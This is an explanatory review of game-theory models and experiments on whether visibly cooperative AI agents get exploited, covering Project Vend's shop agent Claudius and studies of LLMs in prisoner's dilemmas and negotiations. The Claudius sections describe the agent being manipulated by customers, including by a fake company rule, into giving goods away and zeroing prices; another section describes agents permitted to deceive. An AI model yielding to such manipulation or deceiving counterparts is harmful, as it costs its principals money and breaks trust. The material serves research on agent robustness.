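Generosity can pay if it leads the counterpart to contribute more. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, examine a game in which each side chooses an amount of effort. With one of its constants set to 10, a player's payoff is

own effort × (k × other's effort + 10 − own effort)

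If k is positive, each side's effort helps the other, as when two firms promote a joint product. If k is negative, effort hurts the other side, as when they compete for the same customers. A player may also care about the other's payoff, with a positive weight for altruism or a negative one for spite. Earlier work by Alex Possajennikov showed that if players see and respond to each other's preferences, the stable weight is k / (2 − k). This gives the following payoffs:

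| Payoff | k = 0.5, altruist with a weight of 1/3 | k = −1, spiteful player with a weight of −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Each of two selfish players** | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| **Altruist or spiteful player who meets a selfish one** | 44.6 | 12.0 |
| **Selfish player who meets an altruist or a spiteful one** | 46.5 | 9.0 |
| **Each of two altruists or two spiteful players** | 46.9 | 9.4 |

When k is 0.5, the altruist works harder than a selfish player would. Its selfish partner responds by working harder too, which leaves the altruist slightly better off than if it had been selfish. Altruists can therefore spread, even though their selfish partners gain more from each meeting. But too much altruism fails, because two players who value each other's payoff as much as their own get 50 each, while a selfish player who meets one of them gets 51.

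When k is −1, visibility favours spiteful players, because a selfish player backs off when it meets someone willing to hurt it. Spiteful players then spread until everyone earns 9.4, less than the 11.1 they would have earned if they had all stayed selfish.

Both results assume that players respond to what they see. DiGiovanni and colleagues add players who always choose the same action, whoever they face. A spiteful player gets only 10.8 against one who always makes the effort that two selfish players would make, so it no longer gains from its spite. If responding to other players' preferences also lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the ordinary Nash equilibrium action every time.

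A secret handshake can also fail if telling players apart reduces their payoff. In the earlier example with p = 0.1, newcomers earned an extra 0.29 when they met one another. If telling players apart reduced their payoff by 0.01 per encounter, they would gain only after they made up about 3.4 per cent of the population, so a few newcomers could no longer get started. Inefficient behaviour can therefore last even when types are visible.

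The balance changes when players face many different games, because having a separate habit for each game also carries a penalty. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players who divided their time between two games. When the penalty was large enough, players with a single set of preferences took over. These players were mildly altruistic if they split their time equally between games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5. If the games had k = 0.05 and k = −0.75, spending about a tenth of their time in the second, harmful game made them almost as spiteful as spending all of it there.

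A language model is more like a player with one set of preferences than one with separate habits for each task, since the same model may handle refunds, prices and delivery disputes. If its disposition carries over between tasks, the harshest part of its work could affect how it treats everyone. A shop could limit this by giving the model different instructions for each task.

### AI agents that help everyone or only cooperators

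In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) modelled people who play one-off prisoner's dilemmas with one another and with AI agents. Their Samaritan AI always cooperates. Their Discriminatory AI cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, and they assume that it always recognises which is which. The AI agents never change strategy, while people tend to copy whoever earns more.

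The better AI for promoting human cooperation depends on how closely people follow earnings, which the model calls the intensity of selection. At an intensity of 0.1, a person who compares notes with someone earning 2 less copies them 45 per cent of the time, so earnings hardly matter. At an intensity of 1, that falls to 12 per cent. With the payoffs used here, the model's equations for a very large population give the share of AI agents needed to make every person cooperate:

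| Intensity of selection | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 18% | 50% |
| **1** | 86% | 50% |

Samaritan AI gives people more cooperators to copy, but it also makes defection more profitable, because a defector gets 5 from it and a cooperator gets 3. When earnings hardly affect whom people copy, the extra cooperators matter more than the incentive to defect. Discriminatory AI mirrors whoever it meets, so it sets no fixed example, but a cooperator gets 3 from it and a defector gets 1. This works only if a few people cooperate at the start, because otherwise there are no cooperators to copy.

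Zimmaro and colleagues' published version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), kept the main finding that Discriminatory AI promotes more cooperation only when selection is strong. It also found that if people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation is higher when they ignore how well the AI agents are doing.

Discriminatory AI rewards cooperation only if it reads people accurately enough. If it reads a person correctly with probability q, a cooperator's average payoff is 3q and a defector's is 5 − 4q, so defectors do better when accuracy is below about 71 per cent.

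*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a game where one side makes an offer and the other decides how low an offer to accept. Samaritan AI proposers did little to make human receivers insist on fair offers, and had no effect when selection was strong. Discriminatory AI proposers led people on both sides to behave fairly.

None of this work lets the AI types compete, but if half the people cooperate, a Samaritan AI earns 1.5 on average and a Discriminatory AI earns 2. The Samaritan AI earns less unless everyone cooperates, so a business that chose its agents by revenue would drop it even in a society where it did more good.

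### When people choose an AI that can only cooperate

In Ao and Wu's model, people choose an AI to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma. One AI can only cooperate, while the other leaves its user free to defect. Each player sees which AI the other chose, but not what kind of person chose it.

The model has two kinds of people. Selfish people care only about their material payoff. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction from mutual cooperation, on top of the usual 3, so they would rather cooperate than defect if they expect the other side to cooperate. Without the constrained AI, they cooperate only if at least half the population is like them. If fewer are, they expect defection and defect too.

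The constrained AI solves this problem because it makes cooperation certain. If a conditional cooperator adopts it, another conditional cooperator who sees it will cooperate, and each gets 6 instead of 1. Against a selfish person, the adopter gets 0 instead of 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first person to adopt gains 5x and loses 1 − x on average, so adopting is better on average when x is above 1/6. In general, if T, R, P and S stand for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and b stands for the extra satisfaction, the cutoff is (P − S) / (R + b − S).

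Suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 70 per cent of them use the constrained AI:

| Group | Share of population | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators with the constrained AI** | 28% | 1.20 |
| **Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI** | 12% | 1.56 |
| **Selfish people, all with the unconstrained AI** | 60% | 2.12 |

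Everyone earns more than the payoff of 1 they would get without the constrained AI, but selfish people gain most because they can defect against anyone who uses it. Selfish preferences therefore spread, and the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40 per cent towards 1/6, where nobody uses the constrained AI and everyone defects. Without the constrained AI, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent, because everyone would have defected and earned the same.

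Better visibility leaves even fewer cooperators. If people see the other side's AI with probability ρ, and ρ is above 1/3, the share of cooperators falls to 1/(6ρ). That is a third of the population when ρ is 1/2, and a sixth when people always see the other side's AI. Visibility makes the constrained AI worth using even when cooperators are scarce, and selfish people keep gaining as long as anyone uses it. A slightly unreliable constraint also leaves fewer cooperators. If the AI leaves its user free to defect 20 per cent of the time, their share falls to 1/7.

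Letting people refuse to deal can change the outcome, but only if they refuse those who use unconstrained AI. Ao and Wu find an equilibrium in which everyone, selfish or not, uses the constrained AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets 3, so selfish preferences stop spreading. But other equilibria still favour selfish people. If refusing gives each side 1, as walking away does in the customer's game, these equilibria exist whenever more than a sixth of people are conditional cooperators.

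In this model, human preferences evolve, not AI types. The constrained AI disappears only after the people who want it have become scarce, so the model doesn't show that trustworthy agents lose to ruthless ones in a market. People's preferences probably change much more slowly than AI products do, so for now the more important part of the result may be the first, that a visible constraint can produce cooperation when only a sixth to a half of people are inclined to cooperate.

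People also have only two AIs to choose from. Suppose they could choose a third, which cooperated only with agents visibly bound to cooperate with it. It would get 3 against its own kind or the constrained AI, and 1 against the unconstrained AI. The unconstrained AI would get 5 against the constrained AI, and 1 against the third AI or its own kind. Selfish people would therefore do better with the third AI whenever it had more users than the constrained one.

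### When agents can choose their partners

An agent that can leave a bad partner has less need to retaliate. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* models a population in which any two players can leave their current partners for each other if both prefer to. One type of player cares only about the pair's total payoff. This type is generous in the prisoner's dilemma used here, because it cooperates even with a defector, which raises the total from 2 to 5. A generous player who has to play a selfish one earns 0. But two cooperators produce a total of 6, so if players can see each other's types, generous players leave selfish partners and pair with each other. The generous type then does best, earning 3 per player, while the selfish players left behind earn 1 each.

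Generous players are safe in this game because its highest total comes with an equal split. In another of the paper's games, the highest total is 10, but one partner gets 8 and the other 2. Two players can agree to toss a coin for the better role, which gives them 5 each on average. A generous player is equally content to take 2 every time, since the total is the same. If a quarter of the generous players get stuck in that role, their group averages 4.25, and a less accommodating group of the same size averages 5.75. Selfish players can also do badly, because they may fail to sustain the arrangement and get only 3 each.

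An agent that cares only about the total gain has the same weakness when it bargains over a price. Suppose a seller would accept $100 for headphones and a buyer would pay $200. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain of $100, so the agent has no reason to prefer $150 to $195. If it represents the buyer, a tougher seller can take nearly all of the gain.

Two other kinds of preference do at least as well as any competitor in every game the paper considers, as long as players can see each other's preferences. Players of the first kind insist on the highest total payoff and then try to get as much of it as they can. They end up with at least half on average, because any two of them who get less can leave their partners and share the total equally. Players of the second kind also want the highest total but value only dealings with their own kind, so they pair up with one another. Both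 groups cooperate fully, and neither accepts a bad deal from outsiders indefinitely.

When types are hidden, only the preference for one's own kind keeps its advantage in every game. Players who want a larger share may hesitate to leave a poor partner, because the replacement might secretly be a different type. Players who get no satisfaction from outsiders lose nothing by switching. This preference would suit a network of similar agents trading with one another, but a customer can't become one of their kind.

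Visible generosity can also bring an agent more partners. *Runaway Competition* describes this as competitive helping. Help is limited, so individuals compete for the attention of those who can give it, and may help others to make themselves more attractive. Ao and Wu mention a 2014 model by Ed Hopkins in which altruistic behaviour is a costly signal that leads to better matches.

In the customer's game, an honoured deal creates a total of 6. A fair agent that keeps 3 earns 300 from 100 customers. A more generous agent that keeps 2 and gives the customer 4 earns as much from 150 customers. AI agents can often serve extra customers at little cost, so if customers can compare agents before choosing one, an agent may earn more by giving more away. But rivals can also give more away, until agents keep little more than the 1 they would get if the customer walked away. This is ordinary price competition,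 which can happen without any agent having a generous motive.

It also works only if the extra customers are honest. A shop that refunds any bicycle within 90 days will attract people who want to borrow one for the summer. If 15 of the generous agent's 150 customers each cost it 4 instead of earning it 2, its profit falls from 300 to 210. The shop could keep most of the benefit by refusing refunds to people who have already abused the policy, much as a matching agent stops cooperating with those who defect.

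## In experiments and deployments, how are visibly cooperative agents treated?

In theory, a selfish counterpart cheats an agent that visibly cooperates with everyone. But people often cooperate with strangers, so they might return the agent's cooperation, or choose to deal with it more often because it treats them well. Few studies can detect all of these responses. An experiment that assigns each person a partner, for example, can't show whether people would have chosen that partner themselves.

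### When people know their partner is a machine

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) is one of the clearest tests. 698 people from an online labour market played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, half with another person and half with a learning program called S++. The experimenters told some players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a program, and told others the opposite. This separated the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what players believed their partner was.

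S++ is closer to a matching agent than to a generous one. It rewards cooperation, sometimes forgives a lapse, and punishes a partner who keeps defecting. Players cooperated with it in 46 per cent of rounds overall, compared with 41 per cent when their partner was human. But when players knew that S++ was a program, they cooperated about ten percentage points less than when they thought it was a person, which eliminated its advantage over human partners.

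In the first round, the partner's supposed identity made no significant difference. By the second and third rounds, people were less cooperative toward a supposed machine whatever it had done so far, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. The experimenters told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these players behaved much like those who had not read the advice.

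Players gained little from holding back, since those who cooperated more with S++ tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). S++ also became less cooperative in response. It keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, starting at the payoff for mutual cooperation, and does less to reach cooperation as the estimate falls. The estimate fell when S++ played with people, and fell further when they knew it was a program. An agent that learns from its counterparts may therefore not keep the disposition it started with.

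The disclosure in this experiment revealed that the partner was a machine, but not how it tended to behave. People might have cooperated more if they had known that S++ would punish them for defecting. Cooperation rates alone also don't show whether people cooperated less because they expected the machine to cheat them or because they were more willing to cheat it.

### Trusted as much, exploited more

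In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by asking people what they expected their partner to do. They ran nine experiments with one-off games, in which each point was worth two cents. The AI partners cooperated about as often as human players had in the same role.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can repay that trust, which gives both 70, or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same amounts, but both players choose at the same time. Chicken is similar to the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns most by cooperating too, so neither player can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates. In a new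 game called Reciprocity, each player first takes a risk on the other, and then one of them either splits $2 equally or takes it all.

| Decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 86% | 80% |
| **Reciprocity, final decision** | 43% | 22% |

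People did not expect the AI to behave worse than a human. Among second players in the Trust game, 83 per cent expected an AI to cooperate and 79 per cent expected a human to. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 per cent of those who expected a human to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 54 per cent of those who expected an AI to cooperate. The difference in Stag Hunt was not statistically significant, so a wish to beat the AI probably doesn't explain the results. In the Reciprocity game, people who took all the money felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI.

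At these rates, a machine does better not to trust. A first player can end the game at once and take a safe 30 points, or trust the second player and get 70 if the second player repays and nothing otherwise. Trusting therefore yields more on average only if at least 43 per cent of partners repay. A human who trusted would average about 53 points, and an AI about 24.

Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game with 422 people and Chicken with 214, changing how they described the AI. Some participants read that it earned money for an institution, and others read nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but the effect was weaker in Chicken, partly because people were more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps due to the pandemic.

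An AI agent in a real market usually works for someone, and people may be more reluctant to cheat it if they can picture who will lose money. The experiments did not test this, because the AI's earnings went to an institution rather than to an identifiable person. Karpus and colleagues warn that if companies and legislators publicise that AI is benevolent by default, people may find AI easier to exploit. A published specification could have this side effect if it promised generosity, though a promise not to lie gives people much less to exploit.

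### A different result in Japan

The pattern varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the same Trust game and prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the earlier American players. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated with an AI 42 per cent of the time and with a human 41 per cent. Among second players in the Trust game, 56 per cent repaid an AI and 66 per cent repaid a human.

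They conclude that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan, which is a little stronger than the data support. With so few second players, the ten-point gap in the Trust game could easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The results do support the claim that any such effect in Japan is smaller than the 41-point gap in the United States.

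In Japan, where 56 per cent of people repaid trust, a trusting agent would average 39 points, more than the 30 it could get by ending the game. In the United States, the same visible disposition would earn less than ending the game. Guilt may partly explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

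This study appeared in 2025, but its Japanese data come from the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. In all these experiments, the machine was a simple program that players could not talk to. People may find it harder to treat an agent as an object if it can hold a conversation, but conversation also gives them a new way to exploit it.

### A shopkeeper that couldn't say no

When Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, employees took full advantage of its willingness to agree to requests. The system prompt for the agent, nicknamed Claudius, contained instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part of the prompt contained no instruction to be generous. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too accommodating.

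Customers discovered this by messaging Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat app, and talking it into issuing discount codes. Many other customers then used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25 per cent staff discount made sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

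Some of the losses came from incompetence rather than generosity. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and its largest loss came from buying many of them and pricing them below what it had paid. It also didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

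In the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models and showed Claudius what each item had cost. It let Claudius collect payment before ordering, and required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After these changes, loss-making weeks became rare.

After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but these were only about one in nine of the requests it decided. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. It credits the required checks and better prompts more than Cash, and adds that employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

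The checks tended to raise prices and lengthen the quoted waiting times for honest customers as well as for those trying to trick the shop. Claudius also became harder to talk into a discount, but not much harder to fool in other ways. During a vote on what to name the new chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the same name. Claudius believed it, and soon announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive.

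A human shopkeeper would probably have stopped believing Mihir's friends, but none of the changes Anthropic describes made Claudius treat people who had tricked it differently from other customers. Claudius was therefore still not exploitation-resistant in the sense used in the evolutionary models.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the agent in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started the three-week trial with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase without approval. In the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that it ended more than $1,000 in the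 red.

FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) describes one of the tricks, which required no technical skill. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. The rule was plainly fake, but Claudius set every price to zero when Barry demanded that it stop charging for goods.

Anthropic had invited both groups of customers to try to break the system, so the trials are weak evidence of how often ordinary shoppers would do the same. But a few dishonest customers can be enough to get an agent like Claudius into trouble. Barry's trick made everything free for the whole newsroom, including people who would never have tried it themselves. If one customer in 500 experimented with fake rules, a shop with 1,000 customers a day would average two such customers a day. Later models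 may be better at spotting these tricks, but customers can share the ones that still work.

### How AI agents treat partners that resemble them

Other AI agents might exploit a cooperative agent too, as people might. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-off prisoner's dilemma against another model. They told each model how similar the other's decisions were to its own, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten answers at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

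| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Always defects at 0%, and always cooperates from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperates most at 80%, in seven answers out of ten, then falls back to none |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Always defects |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

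In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated dealt mostly with their own payoff and rarely with the total for both players. Many treated the score as the probability that the other model would make the same choice. A model that reasons this way can expect the other model to match its choice, even though its choice has no effect on the other. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning and disagree about whether it is sound. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other model as a separate decision-maker, so it defected even when the score was 100 per cent.

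Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. Suppose two players both cooperate, and each believes that if it switched to defecting, the other would switch too with probability b. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, a player who switches gets 1 if the other follows and 5 if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4b. Cooperating gives 3, so switching brings no gain once b reaches 1/2. Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium once b exceeds 1/3, because a player who switches to cooperating then expects 3b, which is more than the 1 from defecting.

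A similarity score can protect agents only if it is accurate. But the test that the experimenters used to calculate the score made little or no difference to cooperation. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. An exploiting agent that could attach a high score to itself would get 5 from each of these models. A similarity score therefore needs the same protection against copying as any other label.

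Models were more consistent when they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves. But they nearly always concluded that they were very similar, so faking similarity might not be much harder for an exploiting agent.

### When agents can read each other's strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), each LLM agent wrote a program to play on its behalf, and its opponent could read that program before writing its own next one.

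The experimenters first tested how well models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the experimenters replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

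A check with 88 per cent accuracy would help a customer but would not end exploitation in the market. In the customer's game, about 21 per cent of agents would still exploit customers even if the check were free. The models in this test are now old, and newer ones probably read code more accurately.

In the main experiment, agents had one of three goals. Some tried to maximise their payoff, some tried to do so without deception or exploitation, and some were allowed to deceive. All ran on Kimi K2. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. In the coin game, taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the opponent's colour also costs the opponent 2.

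The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. They made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints, but the cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and copied their opponents' strategies more than the other agents did. The cooperative agents had promised not to exploit anyone, but they had not been told to tolerate exploitation. Their success is therefore evidence in favour of agents that protect themselves, not agents like Claudius.

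An agent could read only its opponent's previous program, so the opponent could change its strategy without warning. Most AI agents also don't write their whole strategy as a short, readable program.

### Friendly agents and their principals' secrets

A friendly agent can, but need not, give away too much in a negotiation. One Claude agent in Anthropic's *Project Deal* offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that its user had let it choose a gift for itself for under $5. This revealed roughly how much more it could pay, and a tougher seller might have asked for $4.99. The seller's agent, also Claude, replied that it loved the idea of the balls going to "a fellow Claude".

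Bargaining experiments have not settled whether warmth is a disadvantage. Project Deal and the simulated market with assigned personas gave conflicting results on whether tough agents get better deals. Neither separates a friendly tone from a willingness to accept a worse price, and only that willingness matters to a seller who wants to exploit an agent.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained agents to protect their principals but did not look at tone. They worked on two weaknesses: revealing private information that the other side could use, and being manipulated into bad decisions by the information they received. They wrote 10,298 examples covering situations such as bargaining, claiming compensation and choosing financial products.

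To teach the agent to keep secrets, the training used a second model, which played the counterpart and tried to work out the principal's private facts from each of the agent's replies. The agent's reward was its progress on the task, from 0 to 1, minus half the share of private information that the counterpart could recover, with more harmful facts counting for more. A reply that completed the task but revealed everything would score 0.5, while one that made two thirds of the progress and revealed nothing would score 0.67. In the training on manipulation, the agent earned rewards for choosing the option that the reliable evidence supported and for giving reasons based on that evidence.

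| Model | Private information leaked | Progress on the task | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
| **Marin-8B** | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8, without this training** | 11% | 66% | 88% |
| **GPT-5.5, without this training** | 19% | 65% | 84% |

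The trained models kept most of their improvement in secrecy when a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the counterpart. Instructing a model to be loyal was less reliable than training. It halved leakage in Llama, but barely changed it in Marin and slightly increased it in Claude Opus 4.8. When trained models leaked something, it was often because they added a supporting fact that nobody asked for.

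An agent could also keep secrets by lying. To check for this, Huang and colleagues took 500 replies from each model before and after training. They had another model flag false or misleading statements, then reviewed its flags. Such statements appeared in at most 3.1 per cent of replies, at similar rates before and after training. Training an agent to protect its principal therefore did not make it noticeably less honest with the other side.

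That check covers only part of what a counterpart cares about. None of the scores in the main results measures courtesy or whether the counterpart got a fair deal, so a model could earn full marks even if it was curt and drove a very hard bargain. The examples also leave out cases where the law requires disclosure, so they don't show whether a trained agent would conceal a cracked frame from someone buying a bicycle.

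Training of this kind might have helped Claudius, since a fake company rule is manipulative information. But partial resistance offers limited protection to an agent that anyone can approach repeatedly. If an agent saw through a trick four times out of five, someone who made ten independent attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent that, the shop would have to keep a record of who had tried before.

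### Would anyone choose a cooperative agent?

The studies differ in which responses to a cooperative agent they could detect:

| Study | Returning its cooperation | Seeking it out | Exploiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues** | Yes | No | Not separately from mistrust |
| **Karpus and colleagues, both studies** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Project Vend** | Only in anecdotes | Partly, through sales | Yes |
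| **Kundu and colleagues** | Yes | No | Partly, through the models' reasoning |
| **Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Huang and colleagues** | No | No | Yes, by simulated counterparts |

The controlled experiments all assigned partners, so they leave out the main way generosity could benefit an agent in a market, which is by attracting more partners. In the American Trust game, an AI that trusted people averaged about 24 points per game, compared with 30 for one that ended the game at once. The trusting AI would earn as much in total if its reputation brought it 27 per cent more games. But this would not hold if the new partners came because they had heard it was easy to cheat.

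We cannot distinguish these two kinds of popularity using sales figures. Project Vend's customers sought Claudius out, but they may have come for the snacks, the novelty or the bargains. Anthropic opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London, partly because employees elsewhere felt left out. Orders for metal cubes rose sharply after one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, but Claudius was selling many of them for less than it had paid, so the extra orders increased its losses.
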